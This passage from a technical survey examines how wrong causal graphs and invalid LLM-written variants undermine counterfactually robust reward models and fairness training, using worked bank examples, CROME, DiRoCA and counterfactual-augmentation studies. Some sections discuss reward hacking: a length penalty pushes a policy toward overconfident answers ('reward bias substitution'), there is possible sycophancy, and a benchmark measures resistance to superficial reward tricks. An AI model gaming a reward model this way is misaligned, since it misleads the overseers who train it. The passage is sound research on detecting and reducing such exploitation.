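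Nobody seems to have tried the full objective on text, but the computation required doesn't explain why. Given a list of variants for each pair, DynaCF already computes almost everything the objective needs. If only the preferred answer varies, the remaining change is to train on the pair with the highest loss instead of reducing the weight of the original. At the rate Srivastava and colleagues estimate for CROME, writing four variants for each of 60,000 answers would cost only about $48. The harder part is knowing which features may change together and whether the resulting variant still deserves its label, because choosing the highest loss will favor any mislabeled variants.

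## When the causal graph is wrong

The examples so far assumed a correct SCM. In practice, a developer has to draw the graph and estimate the equations. Worst-case training won't reveal a mistake in either, because it tests the model only on variants generated from the same SCM. A model can give all the listed twins the same score and still score people and their true twins very differently.

### Wrong arrows and wrong equations

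In the bank example, $E := G + U_E$, $I := G + 2E + U_I$, and the score is $0.5E + 0.5I$. Half the applicants are men, and each noise term has variance 1. Suppose training keeps both 0.5 weights and adds a weight on gender that gives a man and his assumed twin the same score. The table shows the result for the man with $E = I = 1$ under several assumed SCMs. In every row but the last, the developer estimates the strength of the arrows from unlimited data.

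| Assumed SCM | Assumed twin $(E, I)$ | Weight on gender | Remaining score gap between true twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | $(0, -2)$ | −2 | 0 |
| Arrow from education to income reversed | $(0, -2)$ | −2 | 0 |
| No arrow from gender to income | $(0, -1.2)$ | −1.6 | 0.4 |
| No arrow from gender to education | $(1, 0)$ | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| No arrows from gender at all | $(1, 1)$ | 0 | 2 |
| Correct graph, but education's effect on income set to 1.5 instead of 2 | $(0, -1.5)$ | −1.75 | 0.25 |

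If the graph is missing an arrow from gender, part of gender's influence stays in the score. The worst arrow to omit is the one to education, because education also raises income. When the arrow to income is missing, the estimated effect of education rises from 2 to 2.2, which offsets a little of the loss.

The reversed arrow does no harm here. Nothing in the model causes gender, so gender's total effect on education or income is the average difference between men and women. Any linear SCM with both of gender's arrows reproduces those differences. The reversal would matter for a positive $\Delta$, because it changes the shape of the ball around each twin.

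Errors about what causes the attribute can be worse. The assumed graph has an arrow of strength 0.2 from nationality to income, so the assumed twin of Bob, the local who earns 0.9, is an immigrant who earns 0.7. Training the model to score them equally in effect adds 0.2 to every immigrant's income. But suppose nationality has no effect on income, and a hidden factor, such as having parents who were born in the country, makes people both richer and more likely to be locals. Bob's true twin then also earns 0.9, but the model scores this twin as if he earned 1.1. A model that ignored nationality would have scored the two equally, so the training creates the gap. The same happens if the arrow really runs from income to nationality.

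A wrong causal graph is a serious problem for response length, because length and quality share causes, such as the difficulty of the question. A developer who changes the length while holding the causal attributes fixed doesn't need to know how length affects those attributes, but does need a correct list of them.

### Why data seldom settle the graph

Some of these errors are detectable from data. If gender had no arrow to education, the two would be independent, but men in the bank's data have one more unit of education on average. The reversed arrow, from income to education, is not detectable when the noise is normally distributed, because a model with $E := -0.2G + 0.4I + U'$ and no education term in the income equation fits the data exactly as well as the true model.

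A hidden common cause is just as hard to detect, because the same correlation can come from a strong hidden cause and a weak direct effect, or the reverse. Observations usually can't determine how strong the hidden cause is, so Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) vary its assumed strength in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*.

Much of this literature assumes additive noise, meaning that each variable is a function of its causes plus an independent noise term. Under this assumption, the data can show which way an arrow points. Let $X$ and $U$ be independent fair coin flips with values 0 and 1, and let $Y := X + U$. Whatever $X$ is, the noise $Y - X$ is a fair coin flip. In the other direction, $X$ must be 0 when $Y = 0$ and 1 when $Y = 2$, but it can be either when $Y = 1$. The uncertainty about $X$ depends on $Y$, so no function of $Y$ plus independent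 noise fits, and the arrow must run from $X$ to $Y$. The main exception is linear equations with normal noise, where both directions fit.

Additive noise also determines the twins, which even a correct graph doesn't. Suppose that immigrants' incomes are evenly spread between 0 and 0.8, and locals' between 0.2 and 1. One SCM with these incomes is

$$I := 0.2N + U$$

with $U$ evenly spread between 0 and 0.8. Another uses the same equation for locals but $I := 0.8 - U$ for immigrants. The graphs are identical, and so are the data, including the data from any experiment that assigned nationality at random. Bob's noise term is 0.7 in both. His twin earns 0.7 in the additive SCM and 0.1 in the other, where training would require the same prediction for a rich local and a poor immigrant. Only the assumption of additive noise rules this out. Ehyaei and colleagues acknowledge that it may not capture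 all real causal relationships.

### A guarantee for estimated equations

If the graph is right and only the equations are uncertain, more data should help. Ehyaei and colleagues prove a version of this for the problem with a shared budget. They train with a causal distance $\hat d$ estimated from $N$ examples, and assume that its error shrinks at some rate $\eta > 0$:

$$|d(v,v') - \hat d(v,v')| \le M_d\, N^{-\eta} \quad \text{for all } v, v'$$

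Let $\mathcal{R}_\Delta(\theta)$ be the worst-case loss under the true distance and the true population, and let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters learned with the estimated distance. When the budget limits the average distance, the bound is

$$\mathcal{R}_\Delta(\hat\theta) - \min_\theta \mathcal{R}_\Delta(\theta) \;\le\; \frac{c_0 + c_1 + c_3\sqrt{\log(2/\epsilon)}}{\sqrt N} \;+\; \frac{c_2}{N^\eta}$$

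with probability at least $1 - 2\epsilon$. The first fraction is the usual cost of having a limited sample. The second is the cost of estimating the causal model, and $c_2$ is proportional to $M_d$. If $\eta = \tfrac12$, four times as much data halves both terms. If $\eta = \tfrac14$, halving the second term takes sixteen times as much data.

The constants are too large for the bound to be very useful in practice. $c_0$ is 96 times a measure of how flexible the class of models is. If that measure equals 1 and the loss is at most 1, then with 10,000 examples the $c_0$ term alone is 0.96, so the bound is almost uninformative. Getting this term below 0.1 takes about 920,000 examples. If the budget limits the average squared distance instead, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are also divided by $\Delta$, which makes them twenty times larger for $\Delta = 0.05$.

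The bound also doesn't apply when the graph is wrong. In the bank example, the true distance between the man and his twin is zero. Without the arrow from gender to education, the estimated distance is 1, because the SCM attributes the whole difference in education to talent. It remains 1 with any amount of data, so no positive $\eta$ satisfies the assumption. The theorem also requires additive noise and no hidden common causes. It assumes a method that estimates the SCM correctly given enough data, so Ehyaei and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that it allows training on real data without knowing the SCM.

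### How much a hidden cause could matter

When the strength of a hidden cause can't be estimated, one can still ask how strong it would have to be to do harm. This approach goes back at least to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. Kilbertus and colleagues apply it to counterfactual fairness. In their first example, a model predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades and admission test scores, with race as the protected attribute.

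1. Fit an SCM without hidden causes, recover each student's noise terms, and train a predictor that uses only these. If the SCM is right, the predictor gives twins the same prediction.
2. Assume that the noise terms of earlier grades and test scores have a correlation $p$, as they would if a hidden factor influenced both. Fit the equations again under this assumption.
3. Generate each student's twin from the new equations.
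4. Give the twin to the original predictor, which recovers the noise terms with the old equations, and record how much the prediction changes.

If $\hat\epsilon_i$ are the recovered noise terms of student $i$ and $\hat\epsilon_i'$ those of the twin, the unfairness of the predictor $f$ is

$$\mathrm{CFU} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big(f(\hat\epsilon_i) - f(\hat\epsilon_i')\big)^2$$

An expert then has to judge which values of $p$ are plausible. With more than two features there are several correlations to choose, so the method uses gradient ascent to search for the worst combination within a limit. This search is an inner maximisation over causal models, but Kilbertus and colleagues use it to test a finished predictor and don't train on the result. They tried it on a 2014 survey of British health service staff, predicting health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation,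 again with race as the protected attribute.

In both examples, unfairness jumped at small correlations, rose slowly over most of the range, and increased faster again near the top. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that, in the law school data, the initial jump comes from a slight misfit of the model and the final increase from numerical instability. Unfairness always stayed below that of two ordinary predictors, one that used race and one that didn't.

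The fair predictor's lower number doesn't show that it treats a person and their twin more equally than ordinary predictors do, because Kilbertus and colleagues measured a different quantity for each. For the fair predictor, they measured how much the prediction changed between a person and a twin, while for ordinary predictors they measured how far the predictions were from the fair predictor's on the same people.

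The setup also makes a small effect likely, because the hidden factor influences the features but never race itself. With linear equations, ignoring the hidden factor wouldn't affect the twins. If the two noise terms in the bank example had a correlation of 0.5, a developer who ignored it would estimate education's effect on income as 2.5 instead of 2, and gender's direct effect as 0.5 instead of 1. Gender's total effect on income would still be 3, so the twins would be correct. Kilbertus and colleagues used polynomials, for which the errors needn't cancel. Their analysis doesn't cover Bob's case, in which the hidden factor influences the attribute, and that case is more worrying when the attribute is length.

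### Missing and extra arrows in an image audit

Drenkow, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, tested how wrong arrows in a causal graph affect estimates of causal effects. They generated ten random graphs, each with five kinds of image damage such as blur, noise and low contrast, where more of one kind could cause more or less of another. They damaged 50,000 photographs according to each graph and ran three image classifiers on them. They then used the graph to estimate how much each kind of damage lowers accuracy, and compared the estimates with the results of intervening.

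With the correct graph, the average error was between 0.8 and 0.9 percentage points. Removing up to four arrows at random added about 0.4 points on average, and adding up to four wrong ones added at most 0.04. These increases are small given that such a graph has only about five arrows. However, the typical effect was a loss of about 5 points, so 0.4 points is roughly 8% of it, and the standard deviation across factors was above 1 point for two of the three classifiers.

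There is little reason to expect counterfactual twins to tolerate errors in the graph as well. In Drenkow and colleagues' study, every kind of damage affected the image directly, and the arrows mattered only for deciding which other kinds to adjust for. In the bank example, the missing arrow to education was one of the routes by which gender affected the score, and omitting it left three quarters of the gap in place. Drenkow and colleagues also measured all the factors, so there were no hidden causes, and they estimated average effects instead of individual counterfactuals.

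The difference between missing and extra arrows probably carries over when there are no hidden causes. An extra arrow does little harm because its estimated strength is near zero, while a missing arrow forces the strength to be exactly zero. With a hidden cause, an extra arrow can be harmful, as it was for Bob.

### Worst cases over the causal model

Since worst-case training already has an adversary, the adversary could also be allowed to change the SCM. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, do this for the noise terms. Their task isn't classification. They want a matrix $T$ that converts a detailed causal model into a simpler one, such as a simulation of lung cancer diagnosis with six variables into one with three. Intervening and then converting should give the same result as converting and then intervening. If $Z_\iota(T)$ is the mismatch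 between the two routes for an intervention $\iota$, their method, DiRoCA, solves

$$\min_T \;\max_{\|\Theta_\ell\|\le r_\ell,\; \|\Theta_h\|\le r_h}\; \mathbb{E}_\iota\, \big\|Z_\iota(T) + T\Theta_\ell^\top - \Theta_h^\top\big\|^2$$

where $\Theta_\ell$ and $\Theta_h$ are changes to the noise terms of the detailed and the simple model. The norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. By the triangle inequality, the inner maximum is at most

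$$\mathbb{E}_\iota\Big[\big(r_h + \|Z_\iota(T)\| + r_\ell\|T\|_2\big)^2\Big]$$

where $\|T\|_2$ is the most that $T$ can stretch a vector.

Felekis and colleagues also tested DiRoCA on errors it wasn't built for. In the linear version of the lung cancer simulation, they learned $T$ with linear equations and tested it on data from non-linear ones. In a separate test, they matched some interventions in the detailed model to the wrong interventions in the simple one. The table shows the average error.

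| Method | Wrong equations | Wrongly matched interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Same method without an adversary | 338.7 | 305.5 |
| DiRoCA, limits set by the theory | 500.1 | 459.1 |
| DiRoCA, limits with the best results | 327.4 | 304.1 |

With the limits that the theory recommends, the error is about 50% higher than without an adversary. The paper claims that DiRoCA consistently beats the alternatives, but in these tests that holds only for limits chosen after seeing the results, and the gain is then at most 3%. DiRoCA did much better in the non-linear version of the simulation, where the best limits halved the error from 18.7 to 9.1, though the theoretical limits only reduced it to 18.2. So robustness to changes in the noise sometimes helps when the equations are wrong, but not reliably.

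DiRoCA assumes that the graphs are known, so the arrows stay fixed. In principle, a larger neighbourhood could make up for a missing arrow. In the bank example without the arrow from gender to education, the man's true twin is at an estimated distance of 1, so any $\Delta$ of at least 1 includes her. But that is ten times the limit used earlier, and the neighbourhood then also includes people whose talents really differ.

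Another option is to train on twins from several candidate graphs, which Kilbertus and colleagues note that earlier work on fairness has done. This can be expensive too. A linear score gives equal results to twins under both the correct graph and the one without the arrow to education only if it is a multiple of

$$I - G - 2E = U_I$$

The bank would have to ignore all talent for education. Adding candidate graphs seems worthwhile mainly when the graphs differ on features that matter little for the prediction.

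### CROME's assumptions about answers

For reward models, the graph has to say which properties of an answer affect which others. Srivastava and colleagues support CROME, which trains on answers with one causal attribute rewritten, with a theorem about an idealised version. All attributes are yes-or-no, the true reward is a polynomial with few terms in the causal attributes, and each rewrite flips exactly one of these attributes. The learning method is a regression that limits the total size of the weights. Roughly, with $k$ causal attributes, $\ell$ spurious ones and $m$ rewritten pairs, the error in the learned weights is proportional to

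$$\frac1k + \sqrt{\frac{\log(k+\ell)}{m}}$$

The number of spurious features has very little effect. With five causal attributes, increasing it from 100 to 10,000 raises the square-root term by only about 40%.

The theorem assumes that spurious features are not effects of causal attributes, directly or indirectly. The assumption is essential, because it means that both answers in a rewritten pair have the same spurious features. Suppose instead that making an answer one unit more complete also makes it $\kappa$ units longer. With weights $w_c$ on completeness and $w_s$ on length, the score gap is

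$$w_c + \kappa\, w_s$$

Training on the pair increases this sum, and it can do so by giving length more weight.

Srivastava and colleagues reject the assumption elsewhere in the same paper, where they write of tie-labelled pairs that changing a causal attribute can change spurious ones and vice versa. They are surely right, since explaining something more fully usually takes more words. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to length, which is one of the paper's main examples of a spurious feature. CROME's good results on pairs where the correct answer is shorter need another explanation, perhaps that the rewrites change length less than they change quality.

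Labeling an answer and its paraphrase or shortened version as a tie may be wrong if a spurious feature affects a causal one. For example, shortening an answer could make it less complete. Srivastava and colleagues give this as a reason for preferring ties under unrelated prompts, which don't require rewriting an answer without changing its quality. But these ties provide little information about how to score relevant answers.

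CROME also depends on the oracle, the language model that lists the causal attributes and writes the variants. To test this, Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with the weaker Gemma 3 27B, which cut CROME's lead over RRM on RewardBench from 5.3 points to 2.6. On their version of reWordBench, CROME with the weaker oracle was about 3 points ahead of RRM and did better on 18 of the 23 transformations. They suggest that CROME works well because of its causal approach and not only because of the oracle's knowledge. The results support a weaker conclusion, because CROME lost about half its lead on RewardBench when the oracle was weaker.

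The test also doesn't show whether the lists are correct. Both oracles may make the same mistakes about what matters in an answer, and replacing one with the other changes the quality of the writing as well as the attributes chosen. A better test would keep the same writer and deliberately corrupt the list, for example by adding a confident tone as a causal attribute or removing accuracy.

### Features on the wrong list

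If a causal attribute is treated as spurious, worst-case training teaches the model to ignore it. Suppose readers value the detail in longer answers, so that a unit of length is worth half a unit of quality. With suitably varied comparisons, ordinary training can learn a length weight of 0.5. Worst-case training on length variants moves that weight to zero regardless of the comparisons. An answer that is two units longer but otherwise half a unit worse is better by 0.5 overall, yet the model scores it 0.5 lower. More data won't help, because the variants of every new example repeat the same mistake.

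Lamparth and colleagues call such a result overcorrection, and distinguish it from removing too much of a feature that really is spurious. A weaker correction fixes the second problem but generally doesn't fix overcorrection, because overcorrection removes useful information along with the bias. They expect features like length to be partly informative, since length can affect quality in several ways at once.

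Leaving a spurious feature off the list can make the model rely on it more. Suppose the toy scorer has a weight $b$ on length and a weight $c$ on formatting. In nine pairs out of ten, the better answer is both longer and more heavily formatted, and in the tenth it is neither. Ordinary training determines only that $b + c = 1.57$, so each weight might be about 0.79. If we instead train on worst-case variants that change only length, the smallest score gap within a neighbourhood is $1 + c - |b|$ for the common pairs and $1 - c - |b|$ for the rest, so the best $b$ is zero. Finding $c$ is then the same problem as finding $b$ was when length was the only spurious feature, and the solution is $c = 1.57$. The scorer now relies on formatting twice as much as it did with equal weights, and it still ranks the tenth pair wrongly.

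Something similar can happen during language model training, even if the reward model's weights are fixed. Lamparth and colleagues call it reward bias substitution. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. Raising the penalty from 0 to 8 points shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens. It also raised the model's stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84, while accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The chance that a correct answer came with more confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed where they had been before training.

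Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. A simpler explanation for part of the effect may be that hedges take up words, so a model trained to be brief drops them and sounds more confident, whether or not the reward model rewards confidence. Either way, the developer's graph needs an arrow between hedging and length, which a penalty on length alone doesn't account for. The drop in trivia accuracy is much larger than the rise in confidence, so the loss of hedges is very unlikely to explain the whole effect.

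The direction of a side effect can be hard to predict. Lamparth and colleagues also examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, which suggests that a length penalty might encourage sycophancy. However, sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

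Ordinary benchmarks may miss these failures. A correction can raise or lower the true reward of the language model trained with it, and it may or may not change other spurious features of the answers:

| True reward after training | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Success | Success with a side effect |
| The same | No effect | Substitution |
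| Lower | Overcorrection | Substitution |

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection, even if the true reward of every answer is known. RewardBench accuracy is one such score. The researchers construct four cases, one for each outcome, that have the same reward model, correction and test answers and differ only in the language model at the start of training. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are.

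Their tests of published corrections suggest that the problem is real. One method, which adjusts scores to remove their correlation with length, reduced the average correlation across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037, measured over all answers in a standard test set. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models then gave higher scores to shorter answers, and for three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one. The prompt is probably a common cause, since some questions call for longer answers and also get higher scores, so a correlation near zero across prompts can hide a strong one within them. The correction also made one of the reward models 3.6 points less accurate at selecting the best of several answers to mathematical problems.

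Lamparth and colleagues found that none of 30 published works on reducing such biases reports enough to establish success. They recommend using the corrected reward model to select answers from at least two different language models, or to train those models briefly, and then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness. This takes less compute than a full training run and would catch the mistakes that matter most in practice, including many that come from a wrong graph. It can still miss a shift to a feature that nobody measures.

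## Whether the variants are valid

Even if the developer's list of causal attributes and spurious features is right, the variants may be invalid. For reward models, a language model usually writes the variants, and it may change more or less than the developer asked for.

### Four requirements

A valid variant has to meet four requirements:

1. The intended feature changed. A shortened answer really is shorter.
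2. Nothing else of consequence changed. The shortened answer has the same facts and is as easy to follow.
3. The text could occur. A person or a language model might have written it in reply to the prompt.
4. The label still holds. If the original answer beat another one, so does the variant, and if the label is a tie, the two answers deserve the same score.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives examples in which GPT-4o was asked to change only the sentiment of a chatbot's answer. In one, it turned an answer about what a criminal justice degree can do into one about what it can't do. This changed the facts as well as the sentiment, so any label that rewarded accuracy was now wrong. In another, the original answer asked whether the user wanted to fold clothes to the same size or perfectly square. After two rewrites, it unnaturally asked whether they should be "annoyingly the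 same size" or "frustratingly square".

The fourth requirement can fail even when the other three hold. For example, if the prompt asks for a 500-word essay, a good essay cut to 100 words should no longer win, even if it is shortened perfectly.

Human checks suggest that variants fail some requirements more often than others. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), GPT-4o-mini inserted flaws into papers, and annotators judged that 90.2% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness as intended, 91.3% were plausible and 79.4% were minimal. The share that met all three conditions must therefore lie between 61% and 79%. The study also used edits that should not affect soundness, such as switching to British spelling, which are closer to twins. One author inspected ten edits of each type and found no change in meaning. This is reassuring, but with only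 ten edits per type, the failure rate for each type could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence).

Rewrites must preserve quality more closely for tie labels than for preference labels. If one answer is better than another by one unit of quality, its rewrite can lose half a unit and still be better. But a tie label between an answer and its rewrite is wrong if the rewrite loses any quality. This may be one reason why adding paraphrase ties to CROME didn't improve its RewardBench average.

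### One invalid variant in a hundred

In the first toy comparison, a single reversed variant was enough for worst-case training to remove the weight on length. A single invalid variant can remove the weight on quality in the same way.

Let the scorer multiply quality by a weight $a$, and hold the length weight at zero. In the original pair, the preferred answer leads by 1 in quality. Each pair has 100 variants. In 99 of them the lead is still 1, but in the last one the rewriter has damaged the preferred answer so badly that it is 0.5 worse than the other answer. It keeps its label as the winner. The score gap is $a$ on the valid variants and $-a/2$ on the invalid one, so the average loss is

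$$L_{\text{avg}}(a) = 0.99\,\log\big(1+e^{-a}\big) + 0.01\,\log\big(1+e^{a/2}\big)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{0.99}{1+e^{a}} = \frac{0.005}{1+e^{-a/2}}$$

With $z = e^{a/2}$, this becomes a cubic equation:

$$z^3 - 197z - 198 = 0, \qquad z \approx 14.51, \qquad a = 2\log z \approx 5.35$$

The scorer has learned to rank answers by quality. On an ordinary pair with a lead of 1, it gives the better answer a probability of 99.5%. The invalid variant has a loss of 2.74, but because it makes up just one part in a hundred, its only effect is to keep $a$ from growing further.

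Worst-case training minimises the larger of the two losses:

$$L_{\text{worst}}(a) = \begin{cases} \log\big(1+e^{a/2}\big) & \text{if } a \ge 0 \\ \log\big(1+e^{-a}\big) & \text{if } a < 0 \end{cases}$$

The first expression rises with $a$ and the second falls, so the minimum is at $a = 0$, where the scorer ignores quality and chooses between answers at random. The size of the damage does not matter, as long as the damaged answer is in fact worse. A variant that loses some quality but is still the better answer has a positive score gap when $a$ is positive, so it does not cause this problem.

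It is pessimistic to assume that every pair has an invalid variant. Suppose instead that each variant is invalid with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. Average training still gives 5.35, however many variants there are. The result of worst-case training depends on how many pairs have at least one invalid variant:

| Variants per pair | Pairs with an invalid variant | Quality weight from worst-case training |
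|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.35 |
| 4 | 3.9% | 4.00 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 3.09 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.19 |

A 1% error rate in the rewriter is tolerable with a handful of variants. It does much more harm when the search is more thorough, because the search finds the rewriter's mistakes as easily as it finds the model's.

### Rewriting twice

Some of a rewriter's mistakes are systematic. For example, GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever else it is asked to change. If a developer compares a reward model's scores for an original with typos and a shorter version by GPT-4o, the shorter version may score higher because of its spelling.

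Reber and colleagues deal with this by rewriting twice. Their aim is to measure how much an attribute affects a reward model's score on average. Let $\mathrm{Re}(y, w)$ be a rewrite of answer $y$ in which the attribute has the value $w$. For an answer that has the attribute ($w = 1$), the obvious estimate of the effect is

$$R(x,y) - R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

Reber and colleagues replace the original with a rewrite of the rewrite:

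$$R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

The double-rewrite method compares a text's first GPT-4o rewrite with its second, so both have clean spelling. A test of the method used film reviews, with typos added only to those that began with a vowel. An initial vowel shouldn't affect a review's score. One review that began with a vowel, with typos in 30% of its words, scored −7.6. Rewritten to begin with a consonant, it scored −5.6, and rewritten again to begin with a vowel, it still scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that an initial vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct estimate of zero. Over the whole dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as the share of typos grew, and the other estimates moved further from zero.

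Across several leading reward models, the double rewrite also gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than the simple difference in score between long and short answers. In one example, a short, badly punctuated answer about video games scored 0.117, GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.155, and GPT-4o's shortened version of that scored 0.147. About four-fifths of the apparent benefit of length seems to have come from tidier writing. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of simply comparing long answers with short ones. The correlations between length and score that Singhal and colleagues measured are open to the same objection. However, the double rewrite may understate the effect of length if the second rewrite doesn't return the answer to its original length.

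Reber and colleagues prove that their estimate is right on average under two assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must follow the same distribution in both directions, and their effect on the score must be additive, with no interaction with the attribute. When the attribute is length, the first assumption probably fails to some degree, because lengthening an answer risks new errors and shortening it risks omissions.

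Even when both assumptions hold, the errors cancel only on average. If the errors in ten rewrites are independent and normally distributed, their mean is close to zero, but the largest, which worst-case training would pick, is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above zero. Double rewriting could still be useful in training, because pairing a rewrite with a rewrite of itself gives both texts the same polish. This would remove the systematic errors but leave the random ones.

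### How good the rewrites are

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains a reward model's preferences by naming a behaviour, such as restating the question, and testing whether the score changes when a language model adds that behaviour to one answer or removes it from another. To make each rewrite more precise, a language model first checks that the behaviour is clearly present in one answer and weak or absent in the other, and marks the phrases that show it. The rewriter then edits around those phrases and is meant to leave the rest unchanged.

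Two AI judges scored the rewrites of 50 answer pairs from 1 to 10:

| Method | Judge | Adding a behaviour | Removing a behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction to rewrite | GPT-5-mini | 9.38 | 7.97 |
| Rewriting around marked phrases | GPT-5-mini | 9.60 | 9.32 |
| Plain instruction to rewrite | GPT-4.1-mini | 9.44 | 8.43 |
| Rewriting around marked phrases | GPT-4.1-mini | 9.49 | 9.19 |

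Marking the phrases helped mainly with removing behaviours, which is harder, perhaps because a behaviour can be spread over a whole answer. Part of the improvement may come from discarding ambiguous behaviours before rewriting. GPT-5-mini judged its own rewrites, though the other judge largely agreed with it.

These scores are high, but they are averages of AI opinions, and worst-case training takes a maximum over the rewrites, so the worst few matter most. One published example shows how an edit that looks good can fail. The prompt asks why cattle can fly. The muddled original answer implies that cattle have wings before saying that they can't fly naturally. The rewriter, told to make the answer more direct, added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. The edit changed the order of presentation, as intended, but it also added a clear, correct statement that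 the original lacked, so a tie label on this pair would be wrong.

When He and colleagues use rewrites for training, they avoid much of this danger by adding a superficial behaviour only to the rejected answer and keeping the label. One of their illustrations adds a claim of "roughly 80–90% confidence" that nothing in the prompt supports. That makes the answer worse, but the label stays correct because the answer was already the rejected one. The same edit to the preferred answer could have reversed the correct ranking. Training on the resulting data raised one reward model's accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial tricks, from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%. However, editing only the rejected answers introduces the one-sidedness that led to overcorrection in the experiments of Bharadwaj and colleagues.

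A prompt can also name what must stay the same. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, did this with restaurant reviews that mention food, service, ambiance and noise. To change the service from bad to good, they told ChatGPT to hold fixed the concepts that were confounders in a causal graph. The prompt could also list concepts that the change might affect, so that the model would let them change too. Both lists come from the graph, so an error in the graph leads to a prompt for the wrong variant.

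The error of each variant was the difference between the change it caused in a classifier's prediction and the change caused by a human-written version of the same edit. This error averaged 0.32 for ChatGPT with instructions alone, 0.30 with three examples in the prompt, and 0.66 for a randomly chosen review with the right kind of service. A small model trained on human edits did best, at 0.28. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of naming the fixed concepts. Averaging over ten rewrites reduced the error of all three generators, with the lowest falling to 0.24. This again suggests that many of the mistakes are random and that they affect an average less than they would a maximum.

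Some unintended changes are easy to measure without a judge. Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, asked GPT-4 Turbo to correct, simplify or complicate students' essays, and compared the results with the originals on seven measures, including length, sentence depth, vocabulary and errors per word. Error correction reduced the errors and left the complexity of the language almost unchanged, as it should. But the simplified version of their sample essay turned the student's "high branded shoes" into "popular shoes", a change in meaning that none of the seven measures would detect.

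### The record of counterfactually augmented data

Training on edited text has a longer history outside reward modelling. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to turn positive film reviews negative and negative ones positive. Like CROME's rewrites, these edits change a causal attribute, not a spurious feature. The editors were told to make the new label apply, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. These instructions are close to the requirements above.

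To control quality, the researchers inspected every review and rejected about 2%. For a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, they had three other workers check each pair and discarded about 9% of the data. Editing took about five minutes per review, and the whole study cost $10,778.

A small neural network trained on the original reviews was right 79.3% of the time on similar reviews but only 55.7% on edited ones. After training on both original and edited reviews, it scored 81.7% and 92.0%, respectively. Words that indicated a film's genre also stopped predicting its rating.

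However, the combined dataset was larger, and both tests used the same kinds of text as the training data. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) controlled for size on the sentence task. They compared models trained on 8,300 examples from the edited dataset with models trained on 8,300 ordinary ones, testing both on sentences from other sources. The models trained on edited data did no better, and they did worse on a test that adds the meaningless phrase "and false is not true" to one of the sentences. Edited copies repeat most of their originals, so the edited dataset had only about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary one.

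Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how correct edits can have this effect. Suppose two causal attributes both indicate the label, and the editors always change only the first. The second attribute agrees with the label in the originals but disagrees with it in the edited copies, where the label has flipped. Across both sets, the second attribute doesn't predict the label, so the model learns to ignore it as it would a spurious feature. In their linear model, if a spurious feature is as strong as the causal attributes together, such edits do more harm than good when the edited attributes carry less than about 77% of the causal signal.

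The experiments support this. A model trained on edits that insert words was right 79.3% of the time on other insertions. It scored 55.0% on edits that add or remove a negation, while a model trained on ordinary data scored 69.3%. Joshi and He also found that the benefit of edited data disappeared beyond about 2,000 examples, and that the editors had reinforced a shortcut. Negation predicted contradiction even more strongly in the edited data than in the original, because the easiest way to contradict a sentence is to put "not" in it.

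The first of these problems should be milder for reward models that compare two answers. If a rewrite changes only accuracy, completeness is the same on both sides and cancels out of the score gap, so the pair gives no evidence about whether completeness matters. The second problem remains because language models also leave regular patterns in their rewrites. CROME limits the damage because its rewrites are preferred in some pairs and rejected in others. A pattern that appears equally in both groups has no consistent link with being preferred, at least until filtering changes the balance between them.

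Validity became a bigger problem when language models replaced human editors. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation* that edits by GPT-3.5 raised small models' accuracy on sentiment by about 11 points when training data were scarce. The edits lowered performance by about 4 points on TACRED, where the task is to identify the relation between two named things in a sentence. When GPT-3.5 did the tasks itself, it was right about 93% of the time on sentiment but scored only 22% on TACRED, too low for it to reliably check whether an edit had changed the answer.

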